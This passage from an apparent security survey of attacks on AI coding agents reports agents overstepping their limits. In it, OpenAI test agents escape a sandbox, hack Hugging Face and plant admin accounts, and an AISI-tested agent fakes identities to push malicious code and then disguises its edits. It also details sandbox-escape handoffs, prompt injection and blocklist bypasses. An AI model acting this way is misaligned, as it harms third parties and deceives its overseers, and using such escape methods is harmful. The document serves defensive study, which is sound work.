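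Vendors had not confirmed all 15 issues when the paper appeared. Two had fixes and CVE numbers, and the paper lists three as duplicates and ten only as reported. Lee and colleagues had already removed issues that vendors considered intended behaviour, so the total depends partly on what vendors counted as a flaw.

IDEsaster, which the security researcher Ari Marzouk published in December 2025, is a larger collection of more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools. In a typical case, a planted instruction leads the agent to make an ordinary edit, and a long-standing feature of the code editor then causes the harm. For example, an editor may automatically download a file that describes how a settings file should look. If the agent puts private data in the web address for that download, the editor sends the data to the attacker. The editor's developers designed such features for files that people wrote.

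### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win money for attacking fully updated products on stage. Its Berlin event in May 2026 had a category for coding agents. Under the main rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), the attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and use the agent in a common way. The rules excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) that crossed no security boundary, as well as attacks that needed an unsafe mode or one without permission checks.

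These rules exclude much of what the experiments on prompt injection measure. A contestant wins nothing for using a web page to make an agent write something offensive. The rules also exclude the automatic approval that AIShellJack relied on. The organisers kept the jailbreak rule for their next contest, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories*.

The daily reports by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, list 11 attempts in the category:

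| Product | Attempts | Worked with new flaws | Worked, but the flaw was already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 attacks worked, but contestants prepare in advance and enter only if they expect to win, so 91% is not the chance that an attack on a coding agent succeeds. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) also reports that the organisers turned some entries away and that an unusually large number of teams withdrew.

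All four attacks on Claude worked on stage, although none showed a new flaw. A known flaw still leaves users exposed until the vendor fixes it. Several teams found similar flaws independently, which suggests that they were not especially hard to find.

Trend Micro traces the flaws in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code to similar causes. Over the years, common developer tools have gained many features that become dangerous when an agent controls them. Agents also ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge.

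Two Zero Day Initiative advisories from September 2026 fit the first explanation. *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a mistake in how Codex handled the arguments of Git commands. *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a mistake in how Codex handled configuration files. Either mistake could let an attacker run code with the user's rights, and OpenAI has patched both.

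### The Week of Sandbox Escapes

On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security disclosed seven issues in four products that were supposed to confine their agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) covers Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, and two code editors, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. Most of the sandboxes use Seatbelt, a macOS feature that limits what a process can do.

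In the most common pattern, the handoff that Commey described, a program outside the sandbox runs a file the agent wrote inside it, or runs a command named in that file.

| Product | What acted outside the sandbox | Why the protection failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension | The agent could replace a program that the extension runs automatically | Fixed |
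| Cursor | The editor's Git extension | The sandbox protected Git's settings only in their usual location | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's hook engine, which runs commands at set moments | The agent could write hooks in another product's format | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor's task runner | One dangerous settings file was missing from a list of blocked files | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
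| Codex | Git | A list of safe commands ignored options that make a command unsafe | Fixed |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers | The agent could give orders to a more powerful program | Fixed by Cursor only |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS | The sandbox allowed everything it did not specifically block | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

The first four issues are handoffs. The Codex issue is a mixed case, because the agent changed Git's settings with a command that Codex ran outside the sandbox. The last two issues don't depend on a planted file. Four of Pillar's seven issues affect Cursor, but Pillar doesn't say how long it tested each product, so the count doesn't show that Cursor is the least safe.

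In the Python case, the outside program was an ordinary editor extension. Many Python projects have a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own Python program and libraries. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that Cursor's Python extension looks for these folders and runs the Python program in each one to learn its version. The agent could replace that program with another, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox without an approval prompt.

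The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, so Lisichkin could make the attack work from folders called "data_cache" and "build_output". Blocking changes to folders with the usual names would therefore not have solved the problem.

Cursor's developers made a similar mistake with Git. Git's settings can name a program for Git to run, so the sandbox blocked changes to the settings file at its normal location. But Git also lets a project store its settings in another folder. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) describes how the agent created a repository that used this option. The editor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran a routine check, which started the program named in the settings.

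Cohen used the Calculator app as harmless proof. In earlier tests, trying to open Calculator from inside the sandbox had produced an error. This time it opened, so a process outside the sandbox must have launched it.

The third Cursor flaw arose from Cursor's ability to read hooks written for Claude Code, which let teams use both products with the same project. If the agent wrote such a hook, Cursor ran it as soon as the agent finished its turn. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, points out that supporting another product's settings also means protecting them. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, lists sandbox escape among the flaw's possible results.

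The delay was longer in Antigravity, where the agent could write a task that ran when the developer next opened the project. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a planted instruction that ended by having the agent ask the user to restart the editor. Until the restart, the task was a backdoor but not yet an escape. The delay gives a defender time to find the file, but anyone who monitors the agent only while it is working will miss the escape.

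Antigravity already blocked changes to several dangerous files in the same folder. Lisichkin argues that adding one more name to the list would leave the next forgotten file exposed. Rashidi reports some independent evidence that supports Lisichkin's doubts about blocklists. A program called ShellSieve uses a language model to propose ways around lists of forbidden commands, then tests them. It found weaknesses in 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 lists from GitHub, depending on the kind of bypass. Those lists block commands rather than files, but whoever writes them also has to think of every dangerous case in advance.

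A list of permitted commands can also fail. Codex treated one Git command as safe because it normally only displays information, but one of its options writes to a file. Commands on the safe list skipped both the approval prompt and the sandbox, so neither could block the write. Fogel notes that Codex did ask for approval to run a common download program, which was not on the list.

### Why a file can be an escape

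Cohen and colleagues divide a coding agent's reach into three parts: what it can run, what files it can write, and what other programs do with those files. A sandbox controls the first two, and the agent broke no rules in any of the four handoffs. The handoffs still count as escapes because the attacker's command ran with the developer's full rights.

A vendor could object that the agent adds no new risk, because editors ran commands from project files long before agents existed. Someone who can put files in a developer's project has always been dangerous, which is why many editors ask developers whether they trust a folder when they first open it.

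But the agent lets a weaker attacker do the same thing. Someone who controls only a web page or a bug report cannot normally put a settings file on a developer's machine, but an agent that follows their instructions will write the file for them. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent that can edit configuration files gives an outsider the powers of someone who controls the whole project. The developer's earlier decision to trust the folder is then out of date, because the folder's contents have changed.

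Cohen and colleagues go further and say that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place." This definition is too broad to be useful, because a coding agent's job is to write code that other programs will run, so no useful coding agent would count as sandboxed.

A narrower rule works better. If a program outside the sandbox automatically runs the agent's file, the case is a sandbox escape. If the developer runs the finished web shop and it contains a hidden flaw, the case is backdoor insertion, because the developer chose to run the code and could have reviewed it first. Some cases will still be hard to place. For example, a developer who starts the project's tests has chosen to run something, but may not know that the agent changed the file that controls how the tests start.

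The rule also affects what testers have to check. They would miss the Antigravity task if they ended the test when the agent stopped, and they would miss all four handoffs if they tested without an editor, its extensions and a developer who reopens the project.

### Code that runs before the sandbox starts

A malicious project can also do harm while the agent is starting. CVE-2026-21852, another of the flaws Rashidi checked against the official register, affected Claude Code before version 2.0.65. A malicious repository could make the program send out data, including the user's Anthropic access key, before the user had agreed to trust the project. The attack doesn't require planting instructions for the model, because the harness sends the data while loading the project.

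*Agent2Shell* (CODE BLUE, 2026), a conference talk based on a Pwn2Own entry, extends this to several products, with more than 20 demonstrations against Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The developer opens a folder, starts the agent and clicks "Trust" at most once. Settings in the folder then run the attacker's code with the developer's full rights, before the approval prompts or the sandbox take effect.

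If the owner had turned on a sandbox that should have confined this code, the result is a sandbox escape, even though the code never ran inside the sandbox. If the product's only safeguard was a question about trust, the attacker has bypassed that safeguard instead. In both cases the entry route is the repository and the mechanism is a flaw in the harness, not prompt injection, so better resistance to planted instructions would not help.

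### Different weak spots from the container experiments

SandboxEscapeBench and the product tests both examine sandbox escape, but their results suggest different fixes. The benchmark's results show a need for stricter container settings and up-to-date patches. By contrast, none of Pillar's seven issues depended on a flaw in the operating system kernel. Most arose because a coding agent shares a project with an editor, Git and other tools that act on the project's files.

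The benchmark has no editor or developer to act on a planted file, so it could not have revealed the handoffs. Pillar's tests provide little evidence about whether an agent could escape a well-configured container by attacking the kernel.

One of the benchmark's loose settings lets a container control the Docker program that created it. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a similar flaw with an agent in a macOS sandbox instead of a container. The agent could send commands to Docker, which then did things the sandbox would have stopped the agent from doing itself, including changing files in the user's home directory. In both cases, limits on the agent fail if it can control a program with more permissions.

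The attacks also require different abilities. In the benchmark, the model has to find and exploit a weakness, and newer models are much better at this. In Pillar's demonstrations, the researchers had already found the weakness and told the agent what to write, so the model only had to follow instructions, which even a weak coding model can do. More capable models therefore make the container attacks more dangerous, while the danger from a known handoff depends mostly on whether the model follows planted instructions. A more capable model told to escape might also discover new handoffs by itself, but neither set of tests measured this.

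Handoffs can still happen after a company moves its agent from a macOS sandbox to a container. If the developer's editor still runs on the host and opens the same project folder, it can act on files the agent wrote. Moving the editor's extensions into the container would confine what they run, but security would then depend more on the container's settings and patches.

### Disagreements about severity

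The three product teams responded differently to the Docker issue, although the attack was nearly identical on each product and all three products blocked most actions by default. Cursor's team agreed that it was a flaw, fixed it and rated it high severity. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid Pillar for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's summary of the series marks the issue as fixed, but Lisichkin's account mentions a fix only from Cursor.

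OpenAI's reason was that the attack depended on the user's settings. It said that under the current permissions, an agent can contact Docker only if the user has explicitly allowed the connection. Lisichkin demonstrated the attack with general network access turned on, so the two sides may be describing different versions of Codex. But Cursor's users also had to turn on network access, and Cursor's team still rated the flaw high. The ratings differ because the two companies gave different weight to an optional setting, not because of the technical facts.

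Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their ratings because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with planted instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that such agents introduce.

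Google's argument is reasonable about how often the attacks will happen, since the task attack works only if the model obeys the planted text and the user later reopens the project. The argument is weaker about whether the protection failed. People use a sandbox partly because a model may obey malicious text, so an attack's reliance on such text is a poor excuse for the sandbox failing.

Some vendors in the *Takedown* study dismissed reports on similar grounds. Lee and colleagues explain that many vendors' security rules did not cover attacks that begin with an action by the user, such as fetching a web page. Such rules exclude most indirect prompt injections against coding agents, because the developer nearly always starts the job.

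Both sides have a financial interest in how flaws are rated. A vendor may prefer a low rating because each serious flaw is bad publicity. Pillar sells a product that detects handoffs on developers' machines, so it benefits if customers consider them serious. A severity score is therefore most useful when it is listed with the settings the attack needs, what the attacker has to control, and who assigned the score.

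## Recorded incidents and the catalogues built from them

Unlike a product test, which shows what an attacker could do, an incident record describes harm to someone who never agreed to a test. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few incidents involving code-executing agents have such detailed records.

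### From a test environment to another company's servers

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents in the intrusion used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They ran in containers without direct internet access and got software libraries from an internal package server.

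On 8 July, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems. On the public internet they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, including 14 in a single dataset, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, copied more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

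This incident involved four of the five classes. The agents escaped their sandbox, took credentials and exfiltrated data. They also created administrator accounts on OpenAI's package server, which gave them a way back in, so the record should list backdoor insertion too. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 such accounts.

The attacker field is harder to fill in. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the correct value is "none". But Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July. Anyone who recorded the case between those dates would have had good reason to list an unknown outsider as the attacker, and the mistake would remain in a database that never revises its entries.

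### An accidental outage

The same investigation uncovered a case of resource exhaustion. In late June, agents in an earlier run gained administrator rights on the package server and used it to share commands, results and credentials with one another. Their traffic became so heavy that the server stopped responding late on 4 July. Responders found the unauthorised access the next day and took the server offline.

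OpenAI describes the outage as an unintended result of the agents' sustained activity. The outage therefore shows that busy agents can exhaust a shared service, but not how often attackers do this on purpose. OpenAI might not have made the outage public if it had not had to explain a much more serious incident a few days later.

### A backdoor that a maintainer refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes another test that reached the outside world that month. The institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

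In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The institute's monitoring had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

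The closest class is backdoor insertion, and the incident should be recorded as "attempted" because the code never became part of the project. It was not a sandbox escape, since the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The mechanism should be recorded as the agent's own choice of method, a value that isn't needed for attacks by outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed.

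### A leak with no attacker

An agent can also expose secrets during routine work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file while reviewing code. It instead collected all the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. The secrets included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The agent had also read entire configuration files in ten sessions.

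The leak was data exfiltration if the passwords appeared in a shared log or a public comment, but not if they reached only the model's provider under an arrangement the company had accepted. Changing the passwords would be sensible in either case. An investigator should check the agent's admission of the leak against logs, because models also produce false reports, such as DeepSeek-R1's claims of successful escapes.

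The table also includes two cases from earlier sections in which an outsider did plant instructions: the attempt to steal a token from the Gemini CLI project and the destructive prompt in an official release of Amazon Q.

| Incident | Attacker | Entry route | Mechanism | Boundary crossed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | None | Unknown software flaws and exposed credentials | From the sandbox to the internet, then into another company | Sandbox escape, credential theft, data exfiltration and backdoor insertion |
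| Package-server outage, July 2026 | None | None | Heavy traffic between agents | The server's capacity | Resource exhaustion |
| AISI test, July 2026 | None | None | The agent's own choice of method | The limits of the test | Attempted backdoor insertion |
| Password leak, reported in November 2026 | None | None | Bulk reading of variables | Depends on who received the passwords | Exposed credentials |
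| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Outsider | Issue report | Indirect prompt injection | Between a stranger's text and the project's instructions | Attempted credential theft |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Outsider | Official software release | Planted prompt | Between a stranger's text and the vendor's product | Intended destruction, outside the five classes |

### Tactics, techniques and case studies in MITRE ATLAS

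ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. It groups techniques by tactic, or the attacker's immediate aim, as does ATT&CK, the older catalogue from which AIShellJack took its techniques. Each ATLAS case study lists the techniques used in one attack or demonstration.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which match the five classes better than OWASP's agentic lists do. Credential Access and Exfiltration correspond directly to two of the classes. Persistence covers backdoors that let an attacker keep access after a restart or password change, but like NIST's definitions of a backdoor, it fits a hidden flaw in payment code less well. Resource exhaustion belongs under Impact, which also includes other disruptions of availability and the destruction of data.

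MITRE added a group of techniques for agents in autumn 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 additions, including these:

- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation:** the attacker gets data out through one of the agent's own tools, such as email.
- **Modify AI Agent Configuration:** the attacker changes the agent's settings, for example to switch off approval prompts.
- **Credentials from AI Agent Configuration:** the attacker takes keys that the agent's settings contain.
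- **AI Agent Context Poisoning:** the attacker plants content in the agent's memory or in the current conversation.

MITRE ATLAS later added sandbox escape as "Escape to Host" in version 5.4.0, released in February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. OWASP's list of 17 threats has no equivalent entry.

A technique can enter ATLAS without having been used in a real attack. Many of the 2025 additions came from a collection that Zenity, which sells security for agents, had built from its own research and other published work. MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity levels to show how strong the evidence is. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

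These labels are very useful to a defender choosing what to fix first, and none of the OWASP lists has anything like them. But a technique counts as Realized after a single real attack, so the label does not distinguish rare methods from common ones. It also does not show how much harm was done. Exfiltration through tools would qualify even if an attacker had used a tool to send out only one unimportant file.

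ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 33 case studies, and EC-Council, a training company, gives a 2026 total of 57. Some of this growth reflects more work on the catalogue rather than more attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 20 new case studies and at least 45 new techniques to a joint project with banks, technology companies and security firms. MITRE also made it easier to submit cases and began updating the catalogue every month, so citations should give the version.

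### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE published a rapid study of attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Dong and colleagues used in their token-draining experiment. MITRE (2026) describes four cases from a ten-day period:

| Date | What researchers found | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, and their settings contained keys for other services | Credential theft |
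| 26 January | A malicious skill in a public registry could run code on users' machines | Depends on what the code does |
| 1 February | One click on a link could change the agent's settings, switch off confirmations and run commands on the host | Sandbox escape |
| 3 February | A web page could plant instructions that OpenClaw then loaded in later sessions | Backdoor insertion |

In the first case, the researcher also got full administrator rights inside the agent's container. This was a serious loss of control but not an escape, because the container still separated the agent from the host.

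MITRE calls these "critical incidents", but in all four cases the findings came from security researchers. The researcher who opened strangers' control panels caused a real incident by Howard and Longstaff's definition if the owners had not approved the access, even without meaning any harm. The poisoned skill was a proof of concept that passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, partly because flaws in the registry let its creators make it look more trustworthy. MITRE does not say how many people ran it.

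The study identified seven techniques new to ATLAS and assigned maturity levels to most of the techniques it listed. It rated most of these Demonstrated. It rated exfiltration through an agent's tools and the compromise of AI software in the supply chain Realized, meaning attackers had used them somewhere, though not necessarily against OpenClaw. Escape to Host was rated only Demonstrated. OpenAI's agents have since escaped a sandbox in a real incident, but it is unclear whether that would raise the level, because MITRE reserves Realized for techniques that a "threat actor" has used, and nobody directed those agents to escape.

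MITRE also uses maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is, which is reasonable when no better data exist. But maturity depends partly on how many researchers examine the agent. OpenClaw was new and popular, so many researchers were examining it at once. A less popular agent with the same flaws would have had fewer demonstrated techniques.

### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on language models, whether or not it runs code. The 2026 edition, published in August, is the first to include recorded incidents in the ranking. OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands" of them in its announcement, but ReversingLabs, a software-security company, gives exact figures from Steve Wilson, the project's founder. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers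 to sort the records, 6,639 (86%) of which contained enough detail.

Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of an entry's weight, and incident data makes up the other quarter. The project's leaders wanted to prevent one unusual year of data from outweighing the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

Incidents can reverse the order of two entries even when they count for only a quarter of the combined score. In this invented example, both scores are out of 100, and the combined score is 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents.

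| Entry | Votes | Incidents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 57.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65.0 |

A wins the vote by 10 points, but B finishes first because it leads by 60 points on incidents. With these weights, the entry that trails in the vote needs an incident lead more than three times its deficit. If it trails by 34 points or more, no incident data can put it ahead, because it would need a lead of more than 100 points.

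This explains how prompt injection could remain first even though, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. For example, an entry with 95 points for votes and none for incidents would score 71.25, more than one with 60 for votes and 100 for incidents.

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections to good defences, which keep many attacks out of public databases. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because OWASP reads a low count as a sign of hard work against the danger, and a high count would have been evidence of the danger itself. The low number may also reflect how incidents are filed. Rashidi classed the Copilot flaw that let planted text switch off approval prompts as command injection, and a classifier that sorted records by programming mistake would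 do the same. Incidents that began with prompt injection could then be counted under other entries.

Calling these records "incidents" can also overstate what happened. A record in a vulnerability database means that someone found a flaw, often a researcher who reported it before any attacker used it. An unknown share of the 7,714 records involved no victim.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth and Misinformation from ninth to seventh. The new formula didn't necessarily cause all three changes. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data agreed on Excessive Agency, so it might have risen on votes alone. The effect of the data is clearest for Misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident data.

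Excessive Agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. It belongs under mechanism in the five-field record, because an agent with too many permissions could leak data, delete it or leave a backdoor. Its rise is a reason to tighten permissions in general, but it doesn't show which of the five classes caused the damage.

Unbounded Consumption matches resource exhaustion much more closely, but its move up the list is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common. OWASP rewrote the entry to emphasise attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker. The entry also includes copying a model by sending it many queries, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as theft of intellectual property. Such an incident would raise the entry's count even if the service never slowed down.

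### Incidents that are missing or counted twice

An incident enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, recognises what it is and decides to publish it. OpenAI nearly failed to notice and recognise its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that the company did not know about it until a week later.

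Some agents had already reached the internet through the package server in May, and an internal team had noticed forbidden access. In June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. If Hugging Face had not also detected the intrusion, the two companies might have taken longer to connect their evidence.

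After finding the malicious code proposal, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few companies keep such complete records of what their coding agents do, which probably explains why two of the best-documented incidents began in tests and had no attacker. Four of the six incidents in the table above had no attacker, but this reflects who keeps transcripts more than the share of harm that attackers cause.

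Credential theft is especially easy to miss. The owner may never notice if the thief uses a copied key only to read files, and changing all keys every month may end the thief's access before anyone discovers the theft. Failed or clumsy thefts are therefore more likely to be recorded than successful ones.

Not everyone who notices an incident has to report it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that three American agencies published in October 2026, including ways to detect and report such incidents. A company that fears bad publicity can keep quiet, while a security vendor that finds the same problem in someone else's product has a commercial reason to announce it.

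Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the totals. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of it, and at least one of the flaws that agents exploited in the package server has its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. A careless collector could count this one break-in as four incidents. The one-click attack on OpenClaw also appears twice, in that register and as an ATLAS case study.

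Anyone compiling a catalogue has to choose what to count. The AISI case could be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. Any of these would be defensible, but a database that counts actions for one organisation and incidents for another would make the first organisation look much more dangerous.

Overlap between sources can also help an analyst estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose two organisations collect incidents independently. One finds 60, the other finds 40, and 12 appear in both. The second organisation found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%, which suggests that it finds about 20% of all incidents. If its 40 are about 20% of the total, there would be about 200 incidents. Together the two recorded 88 different incidents, so about 112 would be missing.

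The estimated total will be too low if some incidents are more famous than others, because both collections will include the famous ones and overlap too much. The estimate also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, since they cannot appear in either collection.

### How the classes compare across kinds of evidence

Experts, experiments and incidents make different classes look important.

| Class | Expert lists | Experiments | Recorded incidents |
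|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | No entry of its own in OWASP's agentic lists; an ATLAS technique since February 2026 | 84% of runs for Mythos Preview, with planted weaknesses | One with serious consequences, at OpenAI |
| Data exfiltration | A tactic in ATLAS; part of the second entry in OWASP's 2026 list | About 56% in both AIShellJack and *Trojan Horse* | The OpenAI case; Realized in ATLAS when done through tools |
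| Credential theft | A tactic in ATLAS; mostly one entry in the agentic Top 10 | 68% in AIShellJack, where searching for a key could count | Present, attempted or possible in three of the six cases above |
| Resource exhaustion | Sixth in OWASP's 2026 list, but no entry in the agentic Top 10 | 5 to 10 times the normal tokens on average with malicious skills | One accidental outage |
| Backdoor insertion | Scattered over several entries | 48.5% to 96% in the larger studies of product code | One refused attempt, and accounts left on OpenAI's server |

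The gap between experiments and recorded incidents is widest for backdoors. Agents wrote hidden flaws into software at high rates in every large experiment, but the clearest recorded attempt failed. One explanation is that real attackers seldom try, perhaps because stealing a key benefits them sooner. Another is that failed attempts are more likely to be recorded, because maintainers can report malicious code they reject but may take years to discover a well-disguised flaw they have merged. The incident record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the small number of cases is a poor reason to skip code review.

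By contrast, a single dramatic case could make sandbox escape look more common than it is. OpenAI's agents in that case were unusually capable, had some safeguards switched off and were working on problems that rewarded breaking into systems. Most coding agents fix bugs, and many run without a sandbox.

Sensitive Information Disclosure, second on OWASP's 2026 list, is one of the few entries where practitioners' views closely match the incident record. The category includes customer data and credentials, whether an attacker took them or a user pasted them into a chatbot by mistake. The match therefore supports protecting secrets, but it doesn't show whether keys leak more often than other data or whether attackers cause most of the leaks.

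A better estimate of frequency would require searching for attacks directly instead of waiting for reports. Nakibly and Babo did this by scanning GitHub, and found about one hidden attack on someone else's agent per 3.3 million items. They searched only for hidden text on one public site, so they would have missed malicious requests in plain view, poisoned packages and anything in private repositories. But they also counted the harmless items, which cannot be counted from incident reports.

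## Matching defences to attack classes

The record of incidents is too limited to show which of the five classes a company could safely neglect, so anyone who runs coding agents needs some protection against each. The matrix below matches defences to classes to show where protection is missing. An attack is a series of steps, and a defence helps only if it breaks one of them, so each cell gives the step that the defence breaks.

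### Eight defences and the steps they break

Short-lived credentials are keys and tokens that expire after minutes or hours. Provenance checks establish where a package, plugin or code change came from and whether anyone has altered it. A command policy is a set of rules about which commands an agent may run and which tool calls it may make. An injection detector is a program, usually a trained classifier, that looks for planted instructions in the text an agent reads.

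| Defence | Sandbox escape | Data exfiltration | Credential theft | Resource exhaustion | Backdoor insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps code away from the host | Blocks reads outside the project | Blocks reads of keys outside the sandbox | – | Blocks writes outside the project |
| Egress control | – | Blocks sending to unapproved addresses | Blocks sending the key to unapproved addresses | – | Blocks the download of an attacker's program |
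| Short-lived credentials | – | End access to further data | End use of the stolen key | End spending with a stolen key | End changes to code with a stolen key |
| Spending and compute limits | Cut off long attempts | – | – | Stop use at the owner's limit | – |
| Code review with provenance checks | Finds a planted file before the editor runs it | Finds private data before publication | Finds keys before publication | Rejects a wasteful plugin before installation | Finds hidden code before release |
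| Command policies | Block orders to more powerful programs | Block commands that read or send data | Block commands that read keys | Block calls to costly tools | Block changes to settings |
| Injection detection | Removes the planted instruction | Removes the planted instruction | Removes the planted instruction | Removes the planted instruction | Removes the planted instruction |
| Human approval | A person refuses a command that would leave the sandbox | A person refuses to send the data | A person refuses to open the key file | A person refuses further spending | A person refuses the change |

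A dash means that the defence breaks no step directly, although it may limit the damage.

Injection detection has the same entry in every column because it acts before the agent does anything harmful. For the same reason, it can't help when there is no planted text, as when a package's code steals keys or an agent exceeds its task without being attacked.

To defend against credential theft, a separate program called a credential broker can hold the key and make requests for the agent, so the agent has no key to read. A short expiry time doesn't prevent the theft, which is complete once the attacker has the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a broker that leaves no secrets on the agent's machine. An injected instruction could still get the agent to misuse the broker, for example to push bad code, so the broker's permissions have to be narrow. PORTICO, a system that Rashidi reviews, withdraws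 each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

Most egress controls check the destination, but an attacker can send data through an approved one. The only paper on egress control in Rashidi's review describes a control that also covers the content, limiting outgoing information to the level of detail the task requires. This greatly reduced successful attacks in hundreds of simulations, but the simulations involved messages between agents rather than coding work.

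Code review can catch a hidden payment rule before a release, but it may come too late to stop a planted file that an editor runs automatically. Changes written by the company's own agent also need review, because agents often write incorrect or insecure code. In SecureVibeBench, a benchmark in Rashidi's review, the best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

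### Defences against the poisoned issue

In the web-shop example, a stranger's issue report led the agent to publish the developer's token in a pull request and write a hidden command into a startup file. An injection detector might have flagged the report. If it hadn't, either a sandbox rule against reading the home directory or a credential broker would have kept the token from the agent.

Egress control would have failed, because the token left through an approved service. A program that searches outgoing changes for keys could have stopped the pull request, unless the agent had encoded the token. A human reviewer could also have stopped it before publication. A ten-minute expiry time would have stopped a thief who checked the page an hour later, but not one whose software was watching it.

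The startup file needs separate protection. The sandbox was supposed to block the write but had a flaw, and code reviewers would not have seen the file because it was outside the project. A program that compares startup files with a known good copy could have found the command if it ran before the developer next opened a terminal.

Protecting the token, searching outgoing changes and checking startup files would therefore defend against most of this attack without requiring anyone to recognise the planted text. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson similarly advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to enforce limits on what it can access and do.

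### Playbooks, techniques and crosswalks

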